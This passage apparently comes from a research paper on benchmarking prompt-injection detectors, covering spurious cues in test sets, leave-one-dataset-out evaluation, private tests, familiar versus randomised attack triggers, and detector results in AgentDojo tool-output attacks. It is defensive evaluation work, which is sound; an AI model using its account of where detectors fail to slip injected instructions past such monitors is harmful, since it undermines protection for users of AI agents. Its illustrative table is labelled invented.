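Bowman and Dahl suggest that experts could add examples to an existing test to correct its cues. In a detection benchmark, the experts could write a benign version of each attack that changes only the requested action. Such pairs also remove cues that nobody has noticed, as long as those cues lie outside the edited words. The edits can still introduce new stylistic cues, and Bowman and Dahl warn that expert-written examples may concentrate on problems that researchers already study.

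Using several independent sources helps reveal cues that pairs within a single collection would share. Across four language models, Fomin found a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 AUROC points between ordinary cross-validation and leaving out one dataset at a time. Deleting information about the source from a detector may not solve the problem, because that information partly overlaps with the information used to recognise attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that also removes duplicates across datasets and fixes one threshold in advance, so a detector has to perform on a new source without adjustment. Results for each source should appear separately, since an average could hide a failure like PromptGuard 2's on Wikipedia.

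A fresh private test prevents developers from training on its wording, but it does not remove cues it shares with public data. If the organisers reuse a public generator with a new random seed, the templates and writing style stay the same. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking for cues, so the organisers should publish the results of their own word audit and release each test once they have replaced it. They should limit how often developers can submit, because developers can use repeated scores to adjust a detector to the hidden examples.

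### If real attackers reuse phrases

A fully randomised test may understate a detector's practical value. Attackers can copy wording that has worked before, and recognising it is useful even if the detector can do nothing else. Schwartz and Stanovsky's defence of default assumptions supports this view, since treating a well-known attack phrase as suspicious is often a sensible default.

Reporting recall with both familiar and randomised triggers answers part of this objection, because it lets users apply the results to their own traffic. The figures for these two detectors are invented:

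| Detector | Recall, familiar phrase | Recall, randomised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 70% |

If 80% of the attacks on an organisation contain the familiar phrase, A catches 86% of them and B catches 78%. If only 20% contain it, A catches 59% and B catches 72%. A is the better choice when the phrase appears in more than about 57% of attacks. A benchmark with only one kind of trigger would hide this, because A would always seem better on the familiar phrase and B on randomised triggers, whatever mix of attacks the organisation faces.

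The calculation requires an estimate of how often real attacks contain the phrase, and neither test can provide one. A's advantage would disappear if attackers stopped using the phrase.

Real traffic can also differ from both versions of the test in ways unrelated to triggers. Szczepaniak and colleagues compared three existing detectors on explosive prompts. PIShield had the lowest accuracy on the static test, at 72%, compared with 80% for PIGuard and 84% for PromptGuard 2. But in AgentDojo, where the detectors examined the output of software tools, only 9.7% of attacks succeeded with PIShield, compared with 22.7% with PromptGuard 2 and 31.7% with PIGuard, even though PIShield's false-positive rate was about half that of the other two.
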